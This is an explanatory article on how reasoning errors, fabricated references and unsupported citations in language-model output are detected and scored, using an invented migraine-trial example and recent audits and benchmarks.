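# Detecting reasoning errors in the output of language models

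## What a reasoning error is and how detectors are scored

A reasoning error is a fault in how reasoning gets from its premises or evidence to its conclusion. Language models make such errors even when every fact they state is true, so checking facts alone will not find them all. Researchers have built many detectors, which are procedures that flag suspected errors in a model's output. Some check for references that do not exist, others compare statements with source documents, and a growing number examine an argument step by step.

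A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on example answers and reward it for good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models "reasoning systems" if they also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are called a chain of thought. For example, one riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. One model answered at once that it was a sugar cube, then argued that a sugar cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

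A detector can inspect a model's chain of thought, or trace, as well as its answer. For an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a web browser, the trace also includes the tool calls and their results. Most detectors first split the trace into steps. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes splitting at sentence ends or blank lines, or asking another model to do it. The choice has some effect on the results because models format text differently, so the same rule can produce short steps for one model and long ones for another.

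### An invented example

In this invented example, a model receives three trial reports and has to determine whether a drug prevents migraine.

In trial A, 60 patients who knew they were taking the drug had two fewer migraine days a month. Trial B, with 900 patients, was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug, and it showed no effect. In trial C, with 100 patients, the drug helped only those with aura, the visual or other sensory disturbances that accompany some people's migraines. The model writes five steps.

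| Step | What the model writes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial A found two fewer migraine days a month. | None |
| 2 | Trial C found a benefit in its patients. | Drops the restriction to patients with aura |
| 3 | A 2021 review by Smith and Lee agrees. | The review does not exist |
| 4 | So the drug removes two migraine days a month. | Ignores trial B |
| 5 | A patient with ten migraine days a month can expect eight. | Correct arithmetic on a bad premise |

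Step 3 is a factual hallucination, a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact. A reader could expose it by searching for the review. But deleting it would leave the conclusion just as bad, and a search for invented references would find nothing else in the trace.

### Four questions about a step

A reasoning step can be judged on whether it is true, whether the sources support it, whether it follows from its premises, and whether the model considered the relevant evidence. The same step can pass some of these tests and fail others.

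A statement can be true even if no document in front of the model supports it. For example, if the model had added that migraine is more common in women than in men, that claim would have been true whether or not any trial report mentioned it. A statement can also be supported but false, if the document itself is mistaken. In *GRACE*, a benchmark (a standard test set) for reasoning over documents, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step context-faithful if the documents directly support every claim it introduces, or if the claim is a valid deduction from them. A plainer term is "grounded". Step 1 of the migraine trace is grounded. Step 2 fits the GRACE category "overreaching claim", which includes generalising from a qualified statement, and step 3 fits the category for fabricated and otherwise unsupported claims.

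Logicians have exact terms for whether a step follows from its premises, which are the statements it relies on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. The argument that all toasters are time-travel devices, because "all toasters are items made of gold" and "all items made of gold are time-travel devices", is valid but unsound because its premises are false. An argument can also be invalid when its premises are true, as when someone concludes that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

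An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. In the GRACE test set, 49.5% of language model traces with at least one ungrounded step reach the correct answer, so the answer alone is a poor guide to the reasoning.

Premises entail a statement if it must be true whenever they are. Entailment is rarely clear-cut in everyday language, so You, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat it as a probability between 0 and 1 in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*. In their example, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets, and a model might give a probability of 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. They also warn against confusing "does not follow" with "is false". The story doesn't entail that Sarah lives in Philadelphia, but she may live there.

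According to Lee and Hockenmaier, some detectors require that earlier steps entail each new step, while others require only that the new step not contradict them. Step 4 contradicts nothing in steps 1 to 3, so a lenient detector would pass it. A strict one would flag it, because two favourable trials and a favourable review do not guarantee that the drug works. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a program that treats facts and inferences separately. It splits a trace into steps, links each checkable step to its premises in a tree, and then combines fact-checking against outside sources with a check in symbolic logic.

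Step 5 follows from step 4, since ten minus two is eight, but step 4 is wrong. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one wrong premise. To find such an error, a detector has to identify which earlier steps a step depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to check it. For step 5, that set contains only step 4. Whether a detector should flag step 5 depends on the user. Someone repairing the trace needs to be sent to step 4, but a patient who reads only the last line needs a warning on that line.

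The remaining question, whether the trace uses all the relevant evidence, is the easiest to overlook because the fault is something missing from the trace. In deductive logic, an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid, but in an argument from evidence, a conclusion that trials A and C make likely can become unlikely once trial B is included. A crude average of trials A and B, weighted by the number of patients, gives a reduction of about an eighth of a day a month (120 ÷ 960) instead of two days. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the relevant rule in 1950 as the "Requirement of Total Evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap measured how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H by a conditional probability, P(H | E). For a scientist's actual belief, E has to be all the relevant evidence available at the time. A model could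 therefore calculate P(H | E) perfectly for trials A and C and still mislead its reader by leaving trial B out of E.

Neglected evidence is evidence that a model never looked for, left out, or had but did not use. The common criteria for judging steps do not cover it well. Lee and Hockenmaier sort those criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence (whether earlier steps supply what a step needs) and utility (whether the step helps to reach the correct answer), and none of the four concerns what a trace omits. GRACE has a category called "evidence neglect", but Pham and colleagues use it for steps where the model claims that information is missing when it is present, or loses track of how something changes through a text, whereas the migraine trace never mentions trial B.

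All four questions concern the text of the trace. A trace is called faithful if its text describes the process that produced the answer, and researchers test for this separately, for example by altering the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model relied on step 2 to reach its answer, the trace is faithful in that respect, even though step 2 misreports trial C. Confusingly, many papers use "faithful" to mean that a text agrees with its source documents.

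### Standards for different kinds of argument

Logical validity, which requires the premises to guarantee the conclusion, is the right standard only for deductive arguments. No trial, however large, can guarantee that a drug will work in patients outside it, so a detector that required validity would flag nearly every conclusion in medicine. Non-deductive arguments need a looser standard, which depends on the kind of argument.

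*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording the reasoning of AI systems in a fixed format, lists ten families of reasoning with a standard and a typical failure for each. A deductive argument must be valid and start from true premises. A statistical argument needs an adequate sample and the right reference class (the group the figures describe), and often fails because the sample is biased or base rates are ignored. A causal argument depends mainly on whether the available data and assumptions can show what an action would bring about. A typical failure is confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

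Chang and Chang use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy for causal claims. The lowest rung holds statements about what occurs together, the next holds statements about what would happen if someone intervened, and the top holds statements about what would have happened had things gone otherwise. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Step 1 of the migraine trace, that people took the drug and had fewer migraine days, belongs on the lowest rung. Step 4 is a claim about what the drug does, so it belongs on a higher rung. The patients in trial A knew what they were taking, and their expectations may account for some or all of the difference, so the move from step 1 to step 4 would be doubtful even without trial B.

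A single recommendation usually mixes several families. Advice to take the migraine drug would combine a diagnosis, a causal claim about the treatment, an estimate of risk and a judgement about what matters to the patient. A detector that catches algebra slips well may still miss errors involving blinding or sample size. Chang and Chang conclude that no objective single number for the quality of reasoning exists, and the scores in their scheme measure only compliance with declared rules. They have not yet tested the scheme experimentally, but this part of their argument does not depend on such a test.

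### Precision, recall and F1

A detector may be a critic, which is a general language model asked to find and explain errors. It may also be a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, or a more conventional program that consults a database. Researchers score them all in much the same way, by comparing the steps they flag with a list of the faulty steps.

Suppose that a detector flags steps 1, 3 and 4 of the migraine trace. Steps 3 and 4 are faulty and step 1 is not. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of faulty steps that the detector flags. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all faulty and it caught two of them, so recall is 0.50. F1 combines the two figures in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

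F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

The scores depend on whether a step that only inherits an error counts as faulty. If the list of faulty steps leaves out step 5 because its arithmetic is correct, recall rises to 2 out of 3 and F1 to 0.67, even though the detector's output is the same. Tests also differ in what the detector has to find. In some, it only has to determine whether a trace contains an error. In others, it has to identify the first faulty step, which here is step 2, and later steps don't affect the score.

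Plain accuracy, the share of all steps that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when errors are rare. If 10 steps in 100 are faulty, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero. Its F1 is also zero, but F1 can be high for a useless detector when errors are common. A detector that flags every step has a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18 on those 100 steps. On the migraine trace, where four of the five steps are faulty, the same detector has an F1 of 0.89.

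An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are in the test set. Pham and colleagues report that the share of ungrounded steps in the GRACE test set ranges from 29.4% on questions from one civil service exam to 49.0% on questions that compare facts from Wikipedia. A detector that flagged every step would get an F1 of about 0.45 on the exam questions and 0.66 on the Wikipedia questions. Some benchmarks instead use a balanced F1, which also accounts for how a detector treats correct solutions.

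Precision and recall are not always equally important. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to find the premises of each step in mathematical solutions, they prioritized recall, since one missing premise can make a step impossible to check. On competition problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 82% and a precision of 51%, so about half of the premises it proposed were not premises. Its F1 was 63%, which alone does not show the gap between precision and recall. When a detector's flags go to a busy reader, low precision may be the worse fault, because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

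### Who decides which steps are faulty

All these scores are calculated from an existing list of faulty steps. People usually compile this list, which is a lot of work for long traces. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces have 16 sections on average and up to 53, and human annotators marked whether each section contains an error.

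Researchers measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For GRACE, two trained annotators judged each trace independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. Kappa was 0.82 on whether a step is grounded and 0.75 on which kind of error it contains. Both figures are good, especially since Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three AI judges had disagreed.

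Agreement on the kind of error can be far lower than agreement on whether an answer is correct. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had one model inspect twelve models' solutions to mathematics problems in eleven languages. One error category covered solutions that mention a required part of the problem and then drop or misuse it. Native speakers and the inspecting model agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on whether a failure belonged in this category (kappa 0.09). Half of the failures showed signs of more than one category, and the program assigned each failure to the first category that matched. This category's share of all failures therefore ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the program tested the categories.

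The category was usable, since two native speakers working independently reached a kappa of 0.66 on the cases where both gave a definite verdict. When Beesetty gave the inspecting model the human reviewers' exact instructions, its agreement with the second group of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the disagreement came from the wording of the original instructions. Some of it came from the test problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem omitted a clause needed for the solution, so the question no longer matched its reference answer, and the inspecting model counted the mismatch as a reasoning failure.

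## Finding references that do not exist

Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier than identifying the kind of reasoning error in a trace, because anyone can look the paper up. A reference checker is a program that does this automatically. It takes a document or a list of references and labels each reference, for example as "verified" or "not found". Most of the evidence on how well these programs work comes from published papers, some of which contain references that a model invented and an author copied.

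### How a reference checker works

The checker first extracts the references. Authors' source files mark where each one begins and ends, but in a PDF the checker has to infer the boundaries, and spaces are often missing. It then splits each reference into authors, title, year, journal or conference, and any identifier. The usual identifier is a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. Papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, have their own codes.

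İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes how the look-up works. If a reference has a DOI or an arXiv code, the program retrieves the title registered under it and compares that with the cited title. If neither confirms the reference, the program searches two large bibliographic databases, Crossref and OpenAlex. It compares titles because an identifier alone proves little. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* gives examples of a DOI that leads to a completely different article and a real clinical trial cited with an invalid DOI.

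Authors mistype titles and drop subtitles, so checkers accept approximate matches. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer title and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The toolkit *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9, which can be too lenient. For example, the invented titles "Deep learning for breast cancer screening" and "Deep learning for brain cancer screening" differ by three edits in 41 characters, so their similarity is 0.93. İlter's program therefore also requires every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the database record.

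That program labels a reference "verified" at a similarity of 0.85 or more and a "partial match" from 0.5 to 0.85. It labels a real work with a wrong identifier a "metadata error". It uses "not found" only if every search ran and none returned a close match. If a database failed to respond, it uses "not checked", because a failed search isn't evidence that a work doesn't exist.

People then check what the program could not verify. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences. Its reviewers followed up any link, DOI or page numbers, and searched the web for the title if there were none. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found nothing, or if the nearest real paper differed in at least two key details, such as title and authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education,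 does not count an incomplete reference as hallucinated if the details it gives are correct. Both rules favour precision over recall, which is sensible when a false positive amounts to a false accusation.

### False alarms and misses

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were correct and 33 had a problem, such as a wrong DOI, a wrong author or a paper that doesn't exist. The precision and recall below are calculated from their counts.

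| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

For four of the five programs, about half of the flags were wrong. HalRef, which is designed for papers in one conference's format, did no better than flagging every reference, which would have a precision of 0.32. The test covered only three documents, but the causes Badalova and Mayr name, such as faulty extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases, are not specific to those documents.

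In İlter's audit of 50 survey papers about language models, the automatic steps left 326 of 9,281 references unsettled. Only 13 of these were fabricated. Another 189 were real works that İlter found as cited or under a later title, 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar works, 19 were real papers missing from the databases, and 18 were real works whose entries the extraction had damaged. Books and non-English journals cause similar false alarms because the databases cover them less well than English-language articles.

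İlter carried out this audit to correct the first version of the same paper, which reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in these 50 surveys could not be found. The program used for that version read PDFs. Where a space was missing after a DOI, it treated the text that followed as part of the DOI, failed to find the result and recorded a hallucinated identifier. Other supposed citations were fragments of tables. When İlter checked the 939 "phantoms" against the surveys' source files, none was a fabricated reference, so the first version's precision was zero. Its recall was also zero, partly because it had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, three of which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. The corrected rate is 13 in 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. İlter was the only person to review the verdicts, which an AI model helped prepare, and four references remain unresolved,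 but neither limitation could raise the rate close to 17%.

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct arXiv code of a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but its authors were invented and its title had the words "with GPT-4" added. Looking up the code would seem to confirm the reference. Eight of the 13 fabrications were among the partial matches because their titles resembled real ones, so reviewers who checked only the "not found" group would have missed them.

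### Two audits of the scientific literature

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (preprints in the social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). A first search by title matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, reducing the unmatched share to 2.33%, and better title extraction reduced it to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of the remaining references.

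Zhao and colleagues estimated how many of the remaining references were invented, without trying to identify which ones. Some references had failed to match long before language models existed, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the researchers subtracted this background rate and counted only the excess. For example, if 1% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% of a million references did so in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 14,000 − 10,000 = 4,000 hallucinated references.

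By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The data ended in that month, so the estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year.

The subtraction works only if the background rate would otherwise have stayed the same. If authors had begun to cite more blog posts, or papers too new for the databases, the excess would include some of those too. But the excess is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. This is consistent with language models being the main cause. The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it,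 so an invented reference that other authors copied could pass.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the other audit, which *The Lancet* published as a research letter in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. A program retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference as printed. It passed mismatches through a series of filters, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated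 if none of them had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports a rise from about 4 to about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, not per 10,000 references. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, or about 36 in 10,000. This is lower than 57 because some papers contain several fabrications. One surgical paper had 18 among the 30 references checked.

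The program's precision was 91%, but the team did not estimate recall, so the number of fabrications the program missed is unknown. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the validation used 500 records. It also quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, as saying that the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods.

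The Lancet audit may have missed most fabricated references. At about 39 checked references per paper, its rate for late 2025 was 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. The audit included only references with a PubMed identifier, so a reference to an invented paper could enter it only if someone had attached another paper's identifier. Many fabrications were probably among the 28.5 million references left out. Some of the gap could also come from real but unindexed works that Zhao and colleagues' estimate counted as fabricated.

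Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024. Topaz's team notes that papers written with the help of language models would have begun to reach the archive at about that time, given the usual publishing delays. But the team does not attribute the rise to any one cause. Paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct, and changes in which journals the archive indexes may have contributed.

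### Why most alarms are false when fabrications are rare

Suppose a checker examines a million references, of which 1,000 are fabricated. It catches 95% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of the real references.

True alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Precision: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.09

About 9% of the flagged references do not exist, even though the checker wrongly flags only 1% of real references. At five minutes a flag, people would need about 900 hours to check them all. To reach 90% precision, the checker would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,500 real references.

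Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the Lancet audit. The successive filters seem to have dealt with it. If the 91% precision holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 are false alarms, or roughly four per million references checked.

The same hypothetical checker would be far more precise on references straight from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 20% and 91% of the references they generated. At 20%, the checker would correctly flag 190 of a thousand references and wrongly flag 8, a precision of 96%. A current model with access to a search engine may well invent fewer. If only 1% were invented, about half of the flags would be right.

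### What conferences, preprint servers and publishers check

Even a 1% false-flag rate is a problem for a conference that rejects papers over a single reference. If errors are independent, about a third of papers with 40 genuine references would receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Organisers therefore have people confirm the flags. ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, ran an automated check on the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026, and senior committee members reviewed every flagged citation. They rejected more than 100 papers, which have to go through the normal resubmission process. GPTZero, which makes a hallucination detector, announced that it would check every reference in every submission to EMNLP 2026, another conference in the field. Senior committee members review the flags there too, but the penalty can include a ban on the authors'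 submissions for 2027. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats hallucinated references as an ethics violation and rejects the papers.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran RefChecker on accepted papers from four conferences, for about four cents a paper in one scan. About one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. RefChecker flagged half of the correct references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but Russinovich and colleagues used a much narrower definition of a hallucinated reference. They counted only non-existent works and seriously wrong author lists, and they searched the web for unresolved cases.

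Authors now risk a year's suspension from arXiv if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that the rule may be impossible to police at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues report that, before the rule came in, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

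Publishers are at different stages of dealing with references that do not exist. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, says that its journals screen new submissions for references that no database can confirm and that editors investigate suspicious ones. She adds that current tools cannot reliably catch realistic fakes. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspect references to their authors and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. PLOS was still exploring its options in May 2026. When Topaz's team finished its audit of published papers, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those affected.

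### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can pass all of these checks when the paper exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "low-hanging fruit" for a similar reason. In the migraine example, a reference checker would accept trial C as a source for the claim that the drug helps every patient.

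## Checking claims against their sources

A citation to a real paper is useful only if the paper supports the claim, and checking that requires reading the paper. Claim checkers automate this by comparing each statement in an answer with a source and reporting the share of statements that the source supports. They test only for support, but *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for example because its study design is weak or its patients were different.

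### From an answer to a score

A claim checker first splits an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "the patients in trial A". Next it takes the passage the answer cites, or searches for one if there is no citation. Finally, a model labels the claim as supported if the passage entails it, contradicted if the passage entails that it is false, and undecided otherwise.

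Suppose a model has read the three migraine trials and writes: "Trial A gave the drug to 60 patients, who had two fewer migraine days a month. Trial B, with 900 patients, confirmed this. Side effects were mild."

| Claim after splitting and rewriting | What the trial reports contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trial A gave the drug to 60 patients. | 60 patients | Supported |
| The patients in trial A had two fewer migraine days a month. | Two fewer days | Supported |
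| Trial B had 900 patients. | 900 patients | Supported |
| Trial B found that the drug reduces migraine days. | No effect | Contradicted |
| The drug's side effects were mild. | Nothing on side effects | Undecided |

The score is the share of claims that are supported, here 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. *FActScore* (2023), which made this method popular, averages that share over many answers. The score measures precision but not recall, so a model that stopped after the first sentence would score 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

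Other schemes grade whole sentences. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) counts a sentence as entailed only if the source entails every claim in it, and as contradicted if the source contradicts any claim. The sentence about trial B would therefore fail. Assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems, are more lenient. They give a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The total divided by the number of citations is the weighted precision, and the total divided by the number of sentences is the weighted recall. Suppose the first two sentences of the migraine answer cite their trials and the third cites nothing. The first sentence earns 1 point, and the second earns 0.5 for the right number of patients even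 though it reverses the trial's result. Precision is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.50.

FActScore originally compared model-written biographies with Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, all facts matter equally, and the source material contains no conflicts. The migraine example breaks the last two assumptions, because the trials conflict and trial B's result matters far more than its number of patients.

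Three projects from 2024 extended the method. SAFE, from Google DeepMind, checks claims against web searches instead of Wikipedia. RefChecker, which is unrelated to the reference checker of the same name, splits text into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as ("trial B", "enrolled", "900 patients"). RAGTruth is a test set of nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators marked the unsupported words. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against both a passage and a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of relations between things such as drugs and diseases.

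### How often citations support the claim

The most detailed recent medical study, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same sections of four American clinical guidelines and was told to attach a word-for-word quote to each claim. A program checked that the quotes matched the guidelines. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotes supported every part of the claim.

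| Model | Claims with an accurate quote | Claims that the quotes fully support | Claims supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the claims without full support had partial support. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and attached a quote that covered the aspirin but not the week. For the last column, the judge looked for the missing evidence in all the sections the model had read. Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims more than doubled, so its main fault was quoting too little of what it had read. Its long sentences partly explain its lower score, but it also scored below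 GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

The judge seems reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85). The conditions favoured the models, though, because Zhang and colleagues had generated the questions from the guidelines and knew that the guidelines contained the answers.

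Studies with less favourable conditions report worse results. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. In *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), four models answered 500 biomedical questions from retrieved abstracts, and only 27–41% of the citations supported their sentences. Giving the models the right documents improved the answers but hardly improved the citations. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 cited articles in standard formats, apparently from memory, and 45–53% of the citations that matched a real article did not support the claim.

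Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have similar problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For GPT-5.4, 100% of the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the citations supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on that last check, with 77%.

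The fact-check score fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4 scored 79% with a limit of two tool calls and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the scoring may also contribute. Their program compares a sentence with each cited page separately. A sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages can therefore fail against both, and such sentences are probably more common after a longer search.

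Reported citation scores depend heavily on the test. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranges from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another benchmark, DRACO, scores only 65% for citation quality. Some tests count sentences and others count citations, and they treat partial support differently, so a score means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

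Some unsupported sentences in these reports are citation errors rather than inventions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another and an "orchestrator" writes the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, its notes contained the information but the citation was missing or incomplete. Agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes, but the AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences.

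### Where checkers go wrong

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove a qualification. If "the drug helped patients in trial C who had aura" becomes "the drug helped patients in trial C", the checker tests a claim that was not in the answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for such losses by putting the split claims back together and estimating the probability that they entail the original. Very short claims may also be slightly harder to judge. One small checker in the *Atomic-SNLI* tests was 92.4% accurate on whole sentences and 91.7% on single facts.

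Splitting helps, however, when a long sentence contains one wrong detail. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a claim about a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Both list the same two effects on nerve cells, but one adds that the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and the other adds that it causes this degeneration. A checker given whole sentences accepted both versions, although they contradict each other. After the sentences were split, it accepted one version and rejected the other. The shared wording had apparently hidden the difference, a common weakness of checkers that rely on word overlap.

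A checker can also fail because it has the wrong text or too little of it. Jin and colleagues ran their small checker, Med-V1, on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, using only the title and abstract of each cited article. It flagged about 5% as contradicted by the cited article. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32. Some of the others were false alarms because the abstract lacked information that the full article might contain.

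People often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to rate 100 pairs of claims and abstracts on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The annotators' individual ratings matched the group's later consensus for 54, 57 and 69 pairs. With only three labels, the figures were 73, 75 and 78.

Such disagreement makes checkers hard to evaluate. On five biomedical test sets, GPT-5 and other large models averaged 72–74% accuracy, and Med-V1, which has only three billion parameters, did about as well. But when annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors, they found that 139 were defensible or involved badly worded claims. They reviewed equal numbers from each test set, so this is not an overall rate, but the checkers are probably more accurate than their scores suggest.

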